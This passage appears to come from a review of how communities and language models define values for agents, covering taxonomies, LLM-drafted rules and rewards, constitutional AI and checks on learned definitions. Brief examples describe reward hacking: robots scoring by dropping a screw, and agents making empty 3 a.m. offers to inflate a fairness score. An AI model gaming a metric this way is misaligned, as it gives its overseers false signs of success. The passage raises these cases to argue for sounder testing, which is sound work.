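| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utilitarian consensus | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Combining each column separately gives the concept an importance of 0.5 and both of its conditions an importance of 0, which breaks the rule that a parent's importance is the average of its children's. Combining only the conditions and then averaging them gives the concept an importance of 0. This follows the rule, but the result doesn't reflect that two of the three members cared about the concept.

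Combining taxonomies with different structures would require several more decisions:

- **Which nodes match.** One member's "reciprocity" may be another's "give and take", and two conditions can look different but always return the same answer.
- **What a missing node means.** A member who has never thought about fair rewards might count as giving them an importance of 0, or the program might leave that member out of the average.
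- **Which concept is more general.** If one member puts equality under fairness and another puts fairness under equality, joining their graphs creates a loop, which the model forbids.
- **What to do with different conditions.** Two members may both want an even workload but set different thresholds for it. A program could average the thresholds, but it can't average p₁ and p₃.

Osman and d'Inverno leave this to future work, and no published method seems to do all of it. They doubt that everyone's taxonomy will have the same structure.

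*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) covers a small part of the problem by including interpretations of values as well as preferences between them. It uses answers from 36 countries in the 2017 European Values Study. For each country, a table of four numbers between −1 and 1 records how religious participants and permissive participants evaluated two alternatives. The paper examines which communities of countries form and converge on shared value systems, and compares the results with those of Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. Two countries can disagree about what a value implies for an alternative, but their tables have the same entries, so the paper doesn't have to match concepts or reconcile different conditions.

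Osman and d'Inverno suggest that people could reach a collective taxonomy through negotiation and argument instead of computation. They expect different people to decide in different settings. A company might set the values of its own robot, a hospital might convene a board, and uHelp's members might vote. Discussion has an advantage over any averaging rule because people can come up with a definition that nobody held at the start.

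## Using language models to draft value definitions

After a group agrees on a sentence defining fairness, an engineer still has to turn it into a condition. A language model can help in two ways. It can *translate* the sentence once into a formal definition, such as a logical rule or a reward function, which ordinary software then applies. Or the developers can keep the sentence as the definition and have a model *interpret* it for each case.

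### From a description to executable rules

Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, present genRTEC, a method for translating plain descriptions of a multiagent system into rules that a computer can run. The rules cover matters such as when a committee chair may close a ballot or when a buyer owes a payment. genRTEC was not designed for values, but a property node, like these rules, is a condition on what agents do, so the method might be able to draft one.

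The rules are written in the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), a logic for tracking what is true as events arrive. An event, such as casting a vote, can start or end a period in which some property holds. Once started, the property holds until an event ends it, without any further rule. A rule can also define a property by combining periods, for example the time when a move in a debate is proper but out of turn.

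genRTEC is a sequence of prompts:

1. Prompt R explains RTEC's vocabulary.
2. Prompt S gives the syntax, with examples of descriptions and the rules they become.
3. Prompt E lists the events in the new system, such as "claim" and "concede" in a debate.
4. Prompt B adds background facts, if there are any.
5. Each prompt G describes one property in a few sentences and asks for its rules.

R and S stay the same for every system, and the user writes the others. Nobody corrects the model along the way. Kouvaras and colleagues found that numbering alternative conditions helps, as does warning the model when a description mentions a property that a later prompt will define. Without that warning, models tended to write inconsistent rules.

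The tests covered seven domains: buying digital goods, committee voting, formal argumentation, ship monitoring, city transport, recognising activities in surveillance video, and clinical guidelines. The hand-written specifications have between 9 and 32 rules. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each generated every specification five times. Software then ran the generated and hand-written rules on the same data, and F1 measured how well the resulting periods matched.

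In each of the six domains with data, at least one model had a perfect or nearly perfect score. Claude had a perfect score in four domains and a nearly perfect one for ships, and GPT-5 had a perfect score for argumentation. There was no dataset for clinical guidelines, so the researchers compared only the text of the rules, which was nearly identical to the hand-written version.

An engineer at uHelp couldn't reliably pick the best of the three models' outputs without a hand-written specification to compare them with. The models may also have seen some of the hand-written specifications used to score them, since five of the seven are public. Kouvaras and colleagues wrote the other two and kept them private for this reason. One of these was for argumentation, so GPT-5's score there is the most convincing result.

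The errors are easy to imagine in a value definition:

| Error | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Or" becomes "and" | A concession should count if it is unobjectionable or if nobody objects. Claude sometimes required both. | Concessions counted much less often than they should |
| Missing rule | Gemini left out the rule that clears votes before a new round. | Old votes could affect later rounds |
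| Extra variable | GPT-5 and Gemini added the merchant to a duty that the buyer owes to a payment server. | Same periods, but slower to compute |
| Redundant rules | GPT-5 wrote rules for something RTEC does automatically. | Almost none |

Suppose the older people's community decides that members may ask for help if they have volunteered recently or are over 75. If "or" becomes "and", the rule bars most of the people the app is for. If a rule that restarts the count every month is left out, a member who needed a lot of help one winter stays in debt for years. The software would run normally with either error.

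### What a property node would need

To use genRTEC for p₁, an engineer would list uHelp's events in prompt E: posting a request, offering help, being chosen and finishing a task. Prompt G would then describe the condition, for example that a member is in balance as long as they have made at least as many offers as requests in the last three months.

This needs counting, but RTEC's main predicates only start, end and combine periods, so the engineer would have to supply the arithmetic as background knowledge. For p₃, that means supplying a measure of how uneven a workload is, which is most of the definition.

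RTEC's output also differs from what a value taxonomy needs. RTEC returns the periods in which a condition holds, while Osman and d'Inverno want a degree of satisfaction. An engineer could use the share of time the condition holds as the degree, so a member in balance for 24 of 30 days would score 0.8. But a member who was one request over for the other six days would get the same score as a member who was ten over.

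The biggest difference is how much the descriptions specify. The prompt for voting specifies when a vote counts and when it lapses, so the model only has to express decisions that somebody has already made. A description such as "Members shouldn't keep asking for help without offering any" doesn't specify a period, a limit or any exceptions. A model would have to choose these itself, and genRTEC's scores don't show how well it would do that.

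A better test for values would start from sentences that communities wrote and compare the generated conditions with members' judgements of particular cases. It should also record how long engineers spend on repairs. Kouvaras and colleagues estimate this effort from how closely a draft's text matches the hand-written rules, but this can miss the time spent finding errors. A wrong "and" may take hours to notice, even though changing it takes seconds.

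### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also draft a reward function, which could spare people the thousands of comparisons that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method uses to learn one. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that hand-written rewards for teams of agents are becoming obsolete. In their example, an engineer spends weeks tuning the rewards of robots that assemble furniture, and the robots then collect points by picking up and dropping the same screw. They propose that a person instead describe the goal in words, and that a language model write the reward function and revise it based on the robots' behavior.

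Under this proposal, the agents still train on a numerical reward, although the title suggests otherwise. A language model writes the reward instead of an engineer.

The evidence comes from other people's work, mostly with single robots. In EUREKA, GPT-4 wrote rewards from a simulator's source code and a task description, and these beat human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 robotics tasks. Text2Reward reached success rates above 94% on new movement tasks. CARD revises rewards without a human by having a language model judge whether the robot's behaviour matches the description.

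Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents remain limited. They propose five experiments but have not run any. One would compare generated rewards with expert ones on hard coordination tasks. In another, 60 people would predict how agents will behave from either a two-sentence description or about 20 lines of code.

It's unclear how much of the success with robots would carry over to values. Su and colleagues note that a robot arm has a target position, so anyone can see whether it got there without looking at the reward function. Fairness has no target position, and if a community had an independent way to measure it, an engineer could use that measure as the definition. CARD's solution is also weaker here, because the model that judges the behaviour may misinterpret "fair" in the same way as the model that wrote the reward.

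Su and colleagues caution that an instruction such as "Agents should cooperate" is ambiguous. It could mean that agents share resources, stay out of each other's way or help each other, and different models, or one model with different prompts, may write quite different rewards for it. Models can also write rewards that look plausible but encourage dangerous behavior. Su and colleagues suggest testing rewards in simulation, checking them automatically, restricting them to safe templates, and requiring human approval where safety is critical. Most demonstrations so far have involved two to ten agents.

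An instruction in plain language can leave out how much weight each value should get. In one proposed experiment, agents train for speed until they are told that "safety is now paramount". The target reward then becomes 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × safety, but nothing in the instruction implies 0.7. Suppose plan X scores 1 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and plan Y scores 0.2 and 0.8. With a safety weight of 0.7, X scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.62. With a weight of 0.9, which fits "paramount" at least as well, Y scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.55.

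For a value-aware system, an engineer should ask the language model for a separate function for each value and get the weights from the people concerned. A single generated reward for "fast but fair help" would mix what fairness means with how much it matters, and people who disliked the result couldn't tell whether to change the definition or the weight.

### Keeping the definition in words

Some language model developers already define values in plain sentences. In *constitutional AI*, people write a constitution, which is a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is less harmful". A model compares possible answers using these principles, and training makes it more likely to give answers that fit them better. The process has no formula for harm, so a lot depends on how people choose the principles and whether the trained model follows them.

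Moral graph elicitation, from *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, starts with a chatbot that interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice. It drops purely practical considerations. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it's open and that it's quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second reflects what they value. The remaining considerations go on a *values card* with a title and a short summary.

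The cards separate meanings that share a label. "Honesty" becomes several cards. One is about doubts about the strength of one's own evidence, another is about how the listener might misunderstand, and a third is about whether the words feel true to oneself. The two uHelp communities would presumably have different cards for fairness, so nobody would need a low coherence score to discover the difference.

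Participants' judgements of which cards are wiser then form the graph. In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked highest. On a question about abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them as experts.

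These figures measure whether people accept the graph. The researchers left training a model on it to future work, so the trial doesn't show that a model would behave as the cards describe.

**Selecting from existing principles.** *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 495 statements from earlier constitutions, the public and psychology, including Schwartz's theory, and narrowed them to 185. A language model rewrote each one as an instruction that begins "Choose the response that". The researchers checked the results by hand, and 88.5% needed no changes.

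The researchers then tested how well each principle predicts what people prefer. A small model, Llama-3-8B, used each principle to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations where people had already chosen. The model's choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Positive wording ("most reliable") raised the odds of a match by 27% compared with negative wording ("least unreliable"), which would turn a 55% match rate into about 61%.

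Kyrychenko and colleagues found that many of the 58 principles in a constitution by the AI company Anthropic led to similar choices, and they used these overlaps to reduce the list to 15. They then fine-tuned one model on each version. Both models were safer than the baseline, and the one trained on the short constitution resisted jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into misbehaving) better than the one trained on the long constitution, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.58.

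The results for individual principles are worse. For each of the 58, Llama-3-8B compared the fine-tuned models' answers with the baseline's. A win rate above 0.5 means that fine-tuning brought the answers closer to the principle:

| Principle | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-aggression | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| Cultural sensitivity towards the audience | 0.577 | 0.633 |
| Universal equality rights | 0.287 | 0.250 |
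| Ethical sensitivity | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| Average of all 58 | 0.455 | 0.459 |

Both constitutions included the principle about equal rights, yet the judge rated the baseline as following it better about three times out of four. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions well but handle abstract goals badly, and fairness is often written as an abstract goal. They also warn that a different judge might give different results, and both the judge and the trained models had only eight billion parameters. Larger models would probably do better, but the study is a reason to test each principle separately instead of relying on an overall safety score.

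A program that tries to infer people's principles from their preferences alone, without their reasons, can get them wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and someone prefers the longer of two polite replies. A program might conclude that the person likes detail, but the person wrote that the shorter reply sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

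Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore starts from written reasons:

1. A language model rewrites each reason as one or more general principles.
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. A language model summarises the most central principles of each group.
4. A program scores the summaries by how well they predict people's original preferences, and keeps the best.

Reasons for preferring one answer rarely mention problems that the model doesn't have. Only 0.7% of the reasons in this dataset were about fairness. So the method also uses general statements from a survey about how AI should behave, 11.5% of which were about fairness. It processes these similarly, but picks the principles from the groups whose members agree most closely. The final constitution had ten principles, five from each source. One is "Act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards in its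 behavior."

Bell and colleagues compared this constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from preferences without the reasons behind them. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 favored the new one, 2 favored the other, and 6 judged them equal.

This doesn't show that the written reasons made the difference, because the new method also included the survey and the other method did not. All 70 participant comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, which suggests that the survey mattered a lot. Testing a third version, with the survey but no reasons, would have helped separate the two effects.

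Another 50 people rated single principles without seeing the whole lists, and the advantage disappeared. On fairness, they even rated the rival's principles higher on average, 4.33 against 4.08 out of 5, although those principles are about things like clear structure and answering the question directly. Such principles are hard to call unfair, so their high ratings are weak evidence that a constitution covers fairness.

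Models trained on the two constitutions also scored about the same on a standard test of social bias, answering 42.3% and 42.7% of questions correctly. But when the researchers read the models' answers to 100 provocative prompts, they found discriminatory content in 6% of the answers from the rival's model and in none from the other. Bell and colleagues call their constitutions candidates that the people concerned should discuss and ratify, since those people have never seen the summarised principles that the program scores.

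### Formulas or sentences

Morgan and Wyner argue for formal definitions in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, which covers 57 papers on software that reasons with values. Most of these papers represent values explicitly as objects or functions. Decisions are easier to trace and explain when a system has well-defined rules. They consider language models less reliable at reasoning, because irrelevant information degrades their answers and better prompts don't reliably fix their errors. A formula also returns the same answer every time for the same data.

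Su and colleagues argue that turning an intention into numbers loses part of it. People who want robots to "collaborate efficiently" mean smooth handovers, little duplicated work and sensible reactions when something goes wrong, and an engineer who writes this as a weighted sum will leave some of it out. A language model trained on many descriptions of good collaboration can supply what is missing. They add that the same sentence works for two agents or twenty, in a warehouse or a hospital.

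I'm less sure that this last point is an advantage for values. Given "Share the work fairly", a model would return an answer in both uHelp communities. But the communities meant different things by fairness, and using the same sentence for both makes that difference easier to miss.

*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* also criticises sentences of this kind, although its own values cards are in words. It grants that letting a model judge its answers by a word like "good" or "wise" could work, but objects that nobody could then know which values the model was applying or make sure that they were better than average, which is much the same worry that formalists have.

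Morgan and Wyner also list problems with formal definitions. The most common limitation in the papers they reviewed is complexity, since comparing many possible outcomes on many values can take too long for a system that has to act in real time. The next most common is that a method designed for one application may not work in another. Formal rules also don't always mention the value they are meant to promote. One system in the review assigns school places in a way that is supposed to improve equality, but its rules mention only facts such as grades and disabilities, so it can't explain a decision in terms of equality any better than a constitution can.

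Much of the disagreement depends on whether the relevant facts are already numbers or have to be interpreted from language. The workload of four volunteers is a list of numbers, which a formula handles better and with less computation than a language model. But whether a doctor respected a patient's wishes depends on what they said to each other, so a person or a model has to interpret the conversation before a formula can be applied.

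Kouvaras and colleagues use language models to write the rules because the models are good at translating into formal languages. They don't use them in the system's daily operation because the models are too slow and expensive to process large streams of events.

### One sentence, both ways

Take the single parents' view that members shouldn't keep asking for help without offering any. One model might translate this into "no more than three requests without an offer" and another into "at least as many offers as requests". Here is how four invented members would fare:

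| Member | Requests | Offers | Passes the three-request rule | Passes the balance rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has just joined | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Helps nearly as often as she asks | 5 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Offered once, a year ago | 12 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Broke a leg last month | 4 | 0 | No | No |

The parents would probably object only to the third member. The three-request rule gives the wrong result for the last two members, and the balance rule gives the wrong result for every member except the third. Both rules are reasonable translations of the sentence, yet a test like genRTEC's would count one as an error only because an engineer happened to write the other.

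An engineer could improve the draft by requiring one offer for every three requests, starting with the fourth request. This gives the right result for the first three members but still gives the wrong one for the member with the broken leg. Changing the ratio won't fix this, because uHelp's log doesn't record injuries.

A model that interprets the sentence directly might get all four right. If the injured member writes "I'm on crutches, could somebody do my shopping?", the model can take that into account even if nobody planned for it. But the third member may write in every request that work has been terrible lately, and the model may accept that too, so members would soon learn which excuses work.

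Inconsistency is another problem. If a model gives the same verdict on a borderline case nine times out of ten, two members with identical records would have an 18% chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) of getting different verdicts, which is unfair. Storing each verdict and reusing it for identical records would help, but a new version of the model might apply the sentence differently and change every borderline member's standing at once.

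Interpretation by a language model also becomes expensive when a program has to score norms that don't exist yet. Su and colleagues estimate that a GPT-4 call costs 1 to 10 cents and takes 1 to 10 seconds. The firefighter experiment on societies simulated 200,000 steps. Judging each one with GPT-4 would cost between $2,000 and $20,000 and take from two days to more than three weeks if the calls ran one after another. Cheaper models and parallel calls would reduce these figures, but a formula does the same job almost for free.

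uHelp could divide the work. A language model would read the messages for one narrow fact, whether a member has said they can't help at the moment, and record the answer. A fixed rule would then compare requests with offers and exempt anyone with that entry. The model would still make mistakes, but members could see the entry about themselves and correct it.

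## Checking a learned value definition before agents use it

Before agents act on a definition that a program has learned or drafted, somebody at uHelp or Hospital del Mar has to accept or reject it. Five checks help with this, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort, because a definition that fails one check doesn't need the rest.

### Agreement with held-out judgements

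Engineers set aside some of the judgements before training and then test whether the definition reproduces them. The hospital plans to create synthetic cases by varying real ones, so all versions of one patient should stay together, either in training or in the test. Otherwise the definition can score well because the training data included near-copies of the test cases. Setting aside all the judgements of one or two doctors also helps show whether the definition fits colleagues who didn't contribute to it.

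Even a test on held-out cases can mislead if the value being tested rarely conflicts with other values in those cases. Suppose a program has learned a definition of autonomy, and doctors have labeled 200 held-out cases to test it. In 180 routine cases, patients want the treatment that would help them most, so autonomy and beneficence agree. In the other 20, patients refuse that treatment, so the two values conflict.

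| Cases | Number | Definition agrees with doctors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Conflicts | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 170 | 85% |

Despite its overall score of 85%, the definition has probably learned to measure whether a treatment helps, which is usually the same as what the patient wants. It fails when the two differ, and the hospital needs it for those cases, since doctors can already tell that giving patients a helpful treatment they asked for respects their autonomy.

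A second definition that gets 80% of both kinds of cases right would score 80% overall, lower than the first. But if doctors consult the system mainly about difficult patients, so that half of the cases are conflicts, the first definition is right 65% of the time and the second is still right 80% of the time.

### Cases where values conflict

The second check therefore scores conflicts separately, against a pass mark that the hospital sets before it sees the results. Twenty cases are too few for this. With 8 of 20 right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%, so the definition might be worse than a coin toss or somewhat better. With 40 of 100 right, the range narrows to about 31% to 50%. The hospital's four values also form six pairs, and 20 cases provide only three or four for each pair.

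Conflicts between values are rare in ordinary records, so someone has to search for examples or write them. The overall score on these examples will be lower than on everyday cases, and engineers shouldn't compare the two scores.

### How reliable the judgements are

Both checks treat people's judgements as correct, but people don't always give the same answer twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) measured how often participants chose the same patient when repeatedly asked which of two should receive a kidney. Participants faced the same choices on ten occasions over two weeks, with the patients and their features in a different order each time.

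*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also used kidney allocation, with eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. It presented the same six choices twice in every session, which helps to distinguish uncertainty from a change of mind. Someone who answers the same question differently within a session is probably unsure, and an engineer can collect more answers to average out the noise. Someone who is consistent within each session but changes between sessions may have changed their mind, in which case the older answers are out of date.

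People can change their answer while thinking about a case. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A definition trained on this person's first answer would conflict with the second, which is probably the better guide.

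A hospital can have doctors mark some cases twice to estimate how much unreliable marks affect a score. Suppose a doctor gives the answer they would endorse on reflection 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. The doctor's two marks on a case then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and even a perfect definition would match only 90% of the marks, so a score of 85% is close to the best possible.

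Unreliable marks can't excuse the 40% on conflicts, though. If doctors are right about conflicts only 70% of the time, a definition that is right in a share *a* of cases will match

0.7a + 0.3(1 − a)

of their marks. Setting this equal to 0.4 gives *a* = 0.25, so the definition would be even worse than its score. Random errors pull every score towards 50%, from below as well as from above.

### Annotators' discretion

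Annotators also have to decide how to apply a principle when it is vague or conflicts with another. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom *discretion* and compare it with that of judges. They measured it in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets in which people had marked the better of two chatbot answers.

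For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each of 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", or whether neither did. There are three possible outcomes:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either.

Buyl and colleagues then define four measures.

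- *Arbitrariness* is how often an annotator goes against a consensus.
- *Supremacy* is how often an annotator sides with one principle when it conflicts with another.
- *Priority* is a weight for each principle, chosen so that the differences between weights predict supremacy. If an annotator sides with "reject cruelty" in 80% of its conflicts with "be helpful", its weight should be higher by about ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4.
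- *Discrepancy* is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders.

Principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs of answers. When the principles agreed on which answer was better, people chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. In HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, but they didn't favor any one principle in every conflict.

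Calling all of these choices arbitrary seems too strong. Neither dataset gives a full list of the principles behind it, so Buyl and colleagues took their 21 principles from another project. The annotators may have cared about something that isn't on that list. There can also be a consensus when only one principle gives a slight preference and the other 20 give none. GPT-4o may misjudge what a principle implies, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Its own arbitrariness was below 1% only because the test compares its choices with its own judgements.

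A hospital could still use the measures by replacing GPT-4o's scores with doctors' scores for each value. If doctors reject a treatment that scores better on every value, the list of values is probably missing one. But adding values won't remove the need for discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that more principles leave fewer cases undecided but are likely to create more conflicts.

### When experts disagree for good reasons

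Suppose two doctors mark a treatment as promoting beneficence and a third marks it as demoting beneficence. If promoting is scored 1 and demoting −1, the average is 0.33. A program that uses this average would learn that the treatment is mildly beneficial, which none of the doctors believes. A majority vote would discard both the third doctor's mark and the reason for it.

When doctors disagree, what the program should learn depends on the reason. If they have assumed different facts about the patient, the engineer should add the missing fact and ask again. If they agree on what the treatment does for each value but weigh the values differently, the engineer should leave the definition unchanged and record the difference in each doctor's weights. If they mean different things by beneficence, that value may need two definitions. The program can't distinguish these cases from the marks alone,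 so the doctors should write a sentence explaining each mark on a difficult case.

Some doctors will still disagree after learning the same facts and hearing each other's reasons. The program should then report that two of three doctors approve, and leave the decision to a person. This makes the software less useful when people most want help, but a single score would hide a choice that someone is entitled to dispute. Buyl and colleagues note that courts build precedents slowly and can correct them, whereas software can repeat one annotator's choice across millions of interactions.

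### Stability when the data or annotators change

For the third check, engineers train the definition several times, leaving out a different annotator or a random part of the data each time. They should then compare the resulting definitions' verdicts rather than their parameters, because two networks with entirely different parameters can give the same verdict on every patient.

The earlier formula for beneficence was c + w·d, where *c* is the change in comfort and *d* the change in independence. Suppose that leaving out each of four doctors in turn gives a *w* of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.1. A treatment that raises comfort by 3 and lowers independence by 2 gets a positive score whenever *w* is below 1.5. Its score is positive for the first three values and negative for the fourth, so the verdict depends on whether one particular doctor took part.

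Cases like this are worth collecting. If there are few, the hospital can have more people mark them, but if there are many, the data leave the meaning too unclear for the definition to be usable. The second round of tagging in Chandak and colleagues' study showed that a new set of annotators can change a lot.

A definition can also be stable and wrong. If every annotator is a doctor, leaving out one at a time won't reveal what nurses or patients would have said.

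### Review by the people concerned

The people whose value it is should see the definition before agents use it, but they can't judge every form of it equally well.

A taxonomy is the easiest kind of value definition to review. The single parents could see that "fairness" includes "balanced give and take" but nothing about people who are ill, and could ask for an exception.

Reviewers need to know the units behind a weight vector. Suppose a community's weights are 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for speed, where a background check on a volunteer adds one point of safety and ten minutes less waiting adds one point of speed. These weights imply that members would wait up to 23 minutes longer for a volunteer with a background check (0.7/0.3 × 10). Members can say whether they would wait that long, which is much easier than judging whether 0.7 is right.

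Value definitions written as formulas are the hardest to check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time, would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, only 45% of their answers were right. They tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate when the rules were valid but less accurate when they weren't. Familiarity with formal methods affected accuracy, but people who had it were particularly prone to overconfidence.

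A grid game is much simpler than a hospital, though the participants had no stake in these rules and might have checked them more carefully if the rules had governed their own lives. Still, the result undermines the idea that a definition is safe because somebody can read it.

Reviewers' tendency to approve also makes their approval weak evidence that a definition is correct. If they approve 80% of correct definitions and 60% of wrong ones, a definition that had a 50% chance of being correct rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57% after approval. An engineer can check how informative approval is by including a few deliberately broken definitions in the review, such as p₁ with its inequality reversed. If reviewers approve those too, their approval of the real one means little.

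Asking people for abstract descriptions of their own morality is also risky. Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, built three tools that assign users a moral theory for software to follow. Twenty people tested them. All three were acceptably easy to use but about equally inaccurate, showing that a tool can be easy to use without being accurate. Even the tool based on validated psychological scales didn't predict some users' moral judgements. The sample was small, though, and a whole moral theory is harder to pin down than fairness in one app.

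Reviewers will therefore do better with concrete cases. An engineer can show them the cases where the definition disagrees with the held-out judgements, the cases whose verdict changed in the stability check, and some with very high or very low scores, then ask whether each verdict is acceptable.

### A trial with agents that optimise for the definition

All four checks so far use behaviour that somebody recorded or imagined, which may not include what agents do to raise their score.

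Suppose uHelp learns from its records that a fair member is one who often offers help. Members agree with this definition in nearly every past case, because people who offered help usually meant it. Agents then start managing members' offers and learn to offer help at three in the morning, when nobody will accept. Offers rise from 100 to 300 a month, which raises the fairness score, but the number of completed tasks stays at 50.

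The trial needs a measure that the agents aren't optimising. At uHelp, engineers could count completed tasks and ask members to judge a sample of the new behaviour without seeing the score the definition gives it. If the score rises but members' judgements don't improve, the definition fails. Engineers can run the trial in simulation first, then with a few volunteers whose agents only make suggestions.

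Buyl and colleagues provide evidence that passing on paper isn't enough. They trained reward models on people's preferences and then used these to train chatbots. The results for Llama-3 8B, given as discrepancy from the human annotators' priorities, are:

| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Chatbot before training on the reward model | 69.0% | 51.3% |
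| Chatbot afterwards | 71.2% | 51.9% |

The reward model had learned people's priorities fairly well, but training the chatbot on it did not bring the chatbot closer to those priorities. However, Buyl and colleagues tested this by asking the chatbot which of two answers it preferred, so its own answers may have improved without a change in how it compares other people's answers.

### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

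An agent built on a language model should be tested while acting as an agent, because its answers to questions about values may not match what it does. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way in simulated workplaces and services, where they can look things up and change records. The benchmark has 394 environments across 16 domains, with 4,335 tasks, and covers 332 values and traits from 28 psychological inventories.

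Dong and colleagues tested 14 models on tasks that each set two values against each other without naming them, and collected more than 60,000 runs. Psychologists checked every task and its two example solutions, one for each value. A language model scored what the agent did against a list of observable behaviours.

They also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and found clearly different value tendencies between the two. So a hospital that approved a model because of its answers about patient autonomy would not know how the model treats autonomy when booking appointments.

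A model's value scores also depend on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses and compared each model's scores for each value. In 74% of these comparisons, the harnesses changed the score by more than one point. By contrast, the 14 models' average scores on any of the four main inventories differed by at most about 1.25 points. The same harness can also affect models in opposite ways. Moving to the Codex harness lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. An approval should therefore cover one model in one harness, and a change to either should trigger a new trial.

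Developers also have to choose where to put a learned set of priorities. Dong and colleagues gave three models a target order for five moral values. An average of 1.3 values ended up in the right place when the order was in the prompt, and 3.7 when it was in a *skill*, a set of instructions embedded in the harness. This comparison favours skills, because the skill result uses the best of three harnesses for each model, while the prompts ran only in a fourth, simpler one. Even so, the models usually didn't follow the whole order, so developers can't assume that an agent has the priorities they wrote down.

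Agent-ValueBench can't show whether an agent follows the single parents' idea of fairness, because the benchmark takes its values from general inventories. But a uHelp team could copy its design, using a simulated app and tasks in which fairness conflicts with quick help. Dong and colleagues warn against optimising agents for such evaluations, since people could use them to steer agents towards undesirable values. Another reason to keep the trial tasks out of training is that agents that have practised on them may pass without having learned anything that applies elsewhere.

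### Who is responsible for a learned meaning

In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes and colleagues propose that a human team decide on the values and what they mean. This is harder to do when a program has learned the meaning. They consider a related case, a simulation in which agents start with random goals and the most successful agents reproduce. No designer chooses the goals that survive, but they deny that these are the machines' own values, because a person designed the test of success and only a person can interpret a surviving goal as expressing a value.

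The same argument applies to a formula that a program finds by search. The program reproduces doctors' marks, and people decide to call the result "beneficence". Anyone who accepts the definition is claiming that the name is accurate.

To make this more than a signature, a team would need:

- the authority to reject the definition, and to withdraw it later
- a record of who supplied the judgements, which version the agents are using and which cases it gets wrong
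- a description in ordinary language of what the definition counts and leaves out, so that a patient can object to it
- a way for staff to overrule it in a particular case.

These checks don't let the team explain every number in a large network, but the team can still be responsible for the conditions under which they tested it and for keeping agents within them. Montes and colleagues would probably still prefer designers to write what each value means.

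The case for human responsibility doesn't depend on the claim that only people can connect goals to moral principles, which has become less convincing now that language models can draft justifications linking the two. Even if a model gave an excellent explanation of why a formula captures beneficence, a patient harmed by the formula would need a person or an institution to hold to account.

### Signs that a definition needs revising

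A value definition that passes every check can still stop fitting when a community's members or their values change. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring for this. It describes a community as being in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values support each other. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a system.

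Possible warning signs include broken norms, open challenges to norms, falling trust and emotional reactions to enforcement. One broken norm may be noise, but a pattern suggests a problem. High compliance doesn't prove that the norms are working well, since people may obey only because they fear a penalty.

Ajmeri and colleagues describe two remedies: the organisation can revise its norms, or members can reflect on their values. A learned definition adds a third possibility, which is that the definition is wrong. An agent that overlooks this might encourage members to rethink their values when it has simply misunderstood them. For uHelp, the signs could be:

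| Sign | Possible cause | What to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many members ignore a norm that scores as fair | The norm or the definition no longer fits | Members' verdicts on recent cases |
| Members obey a norm but complain about it | They fear a penalty | Whether they would keep the norm without one |
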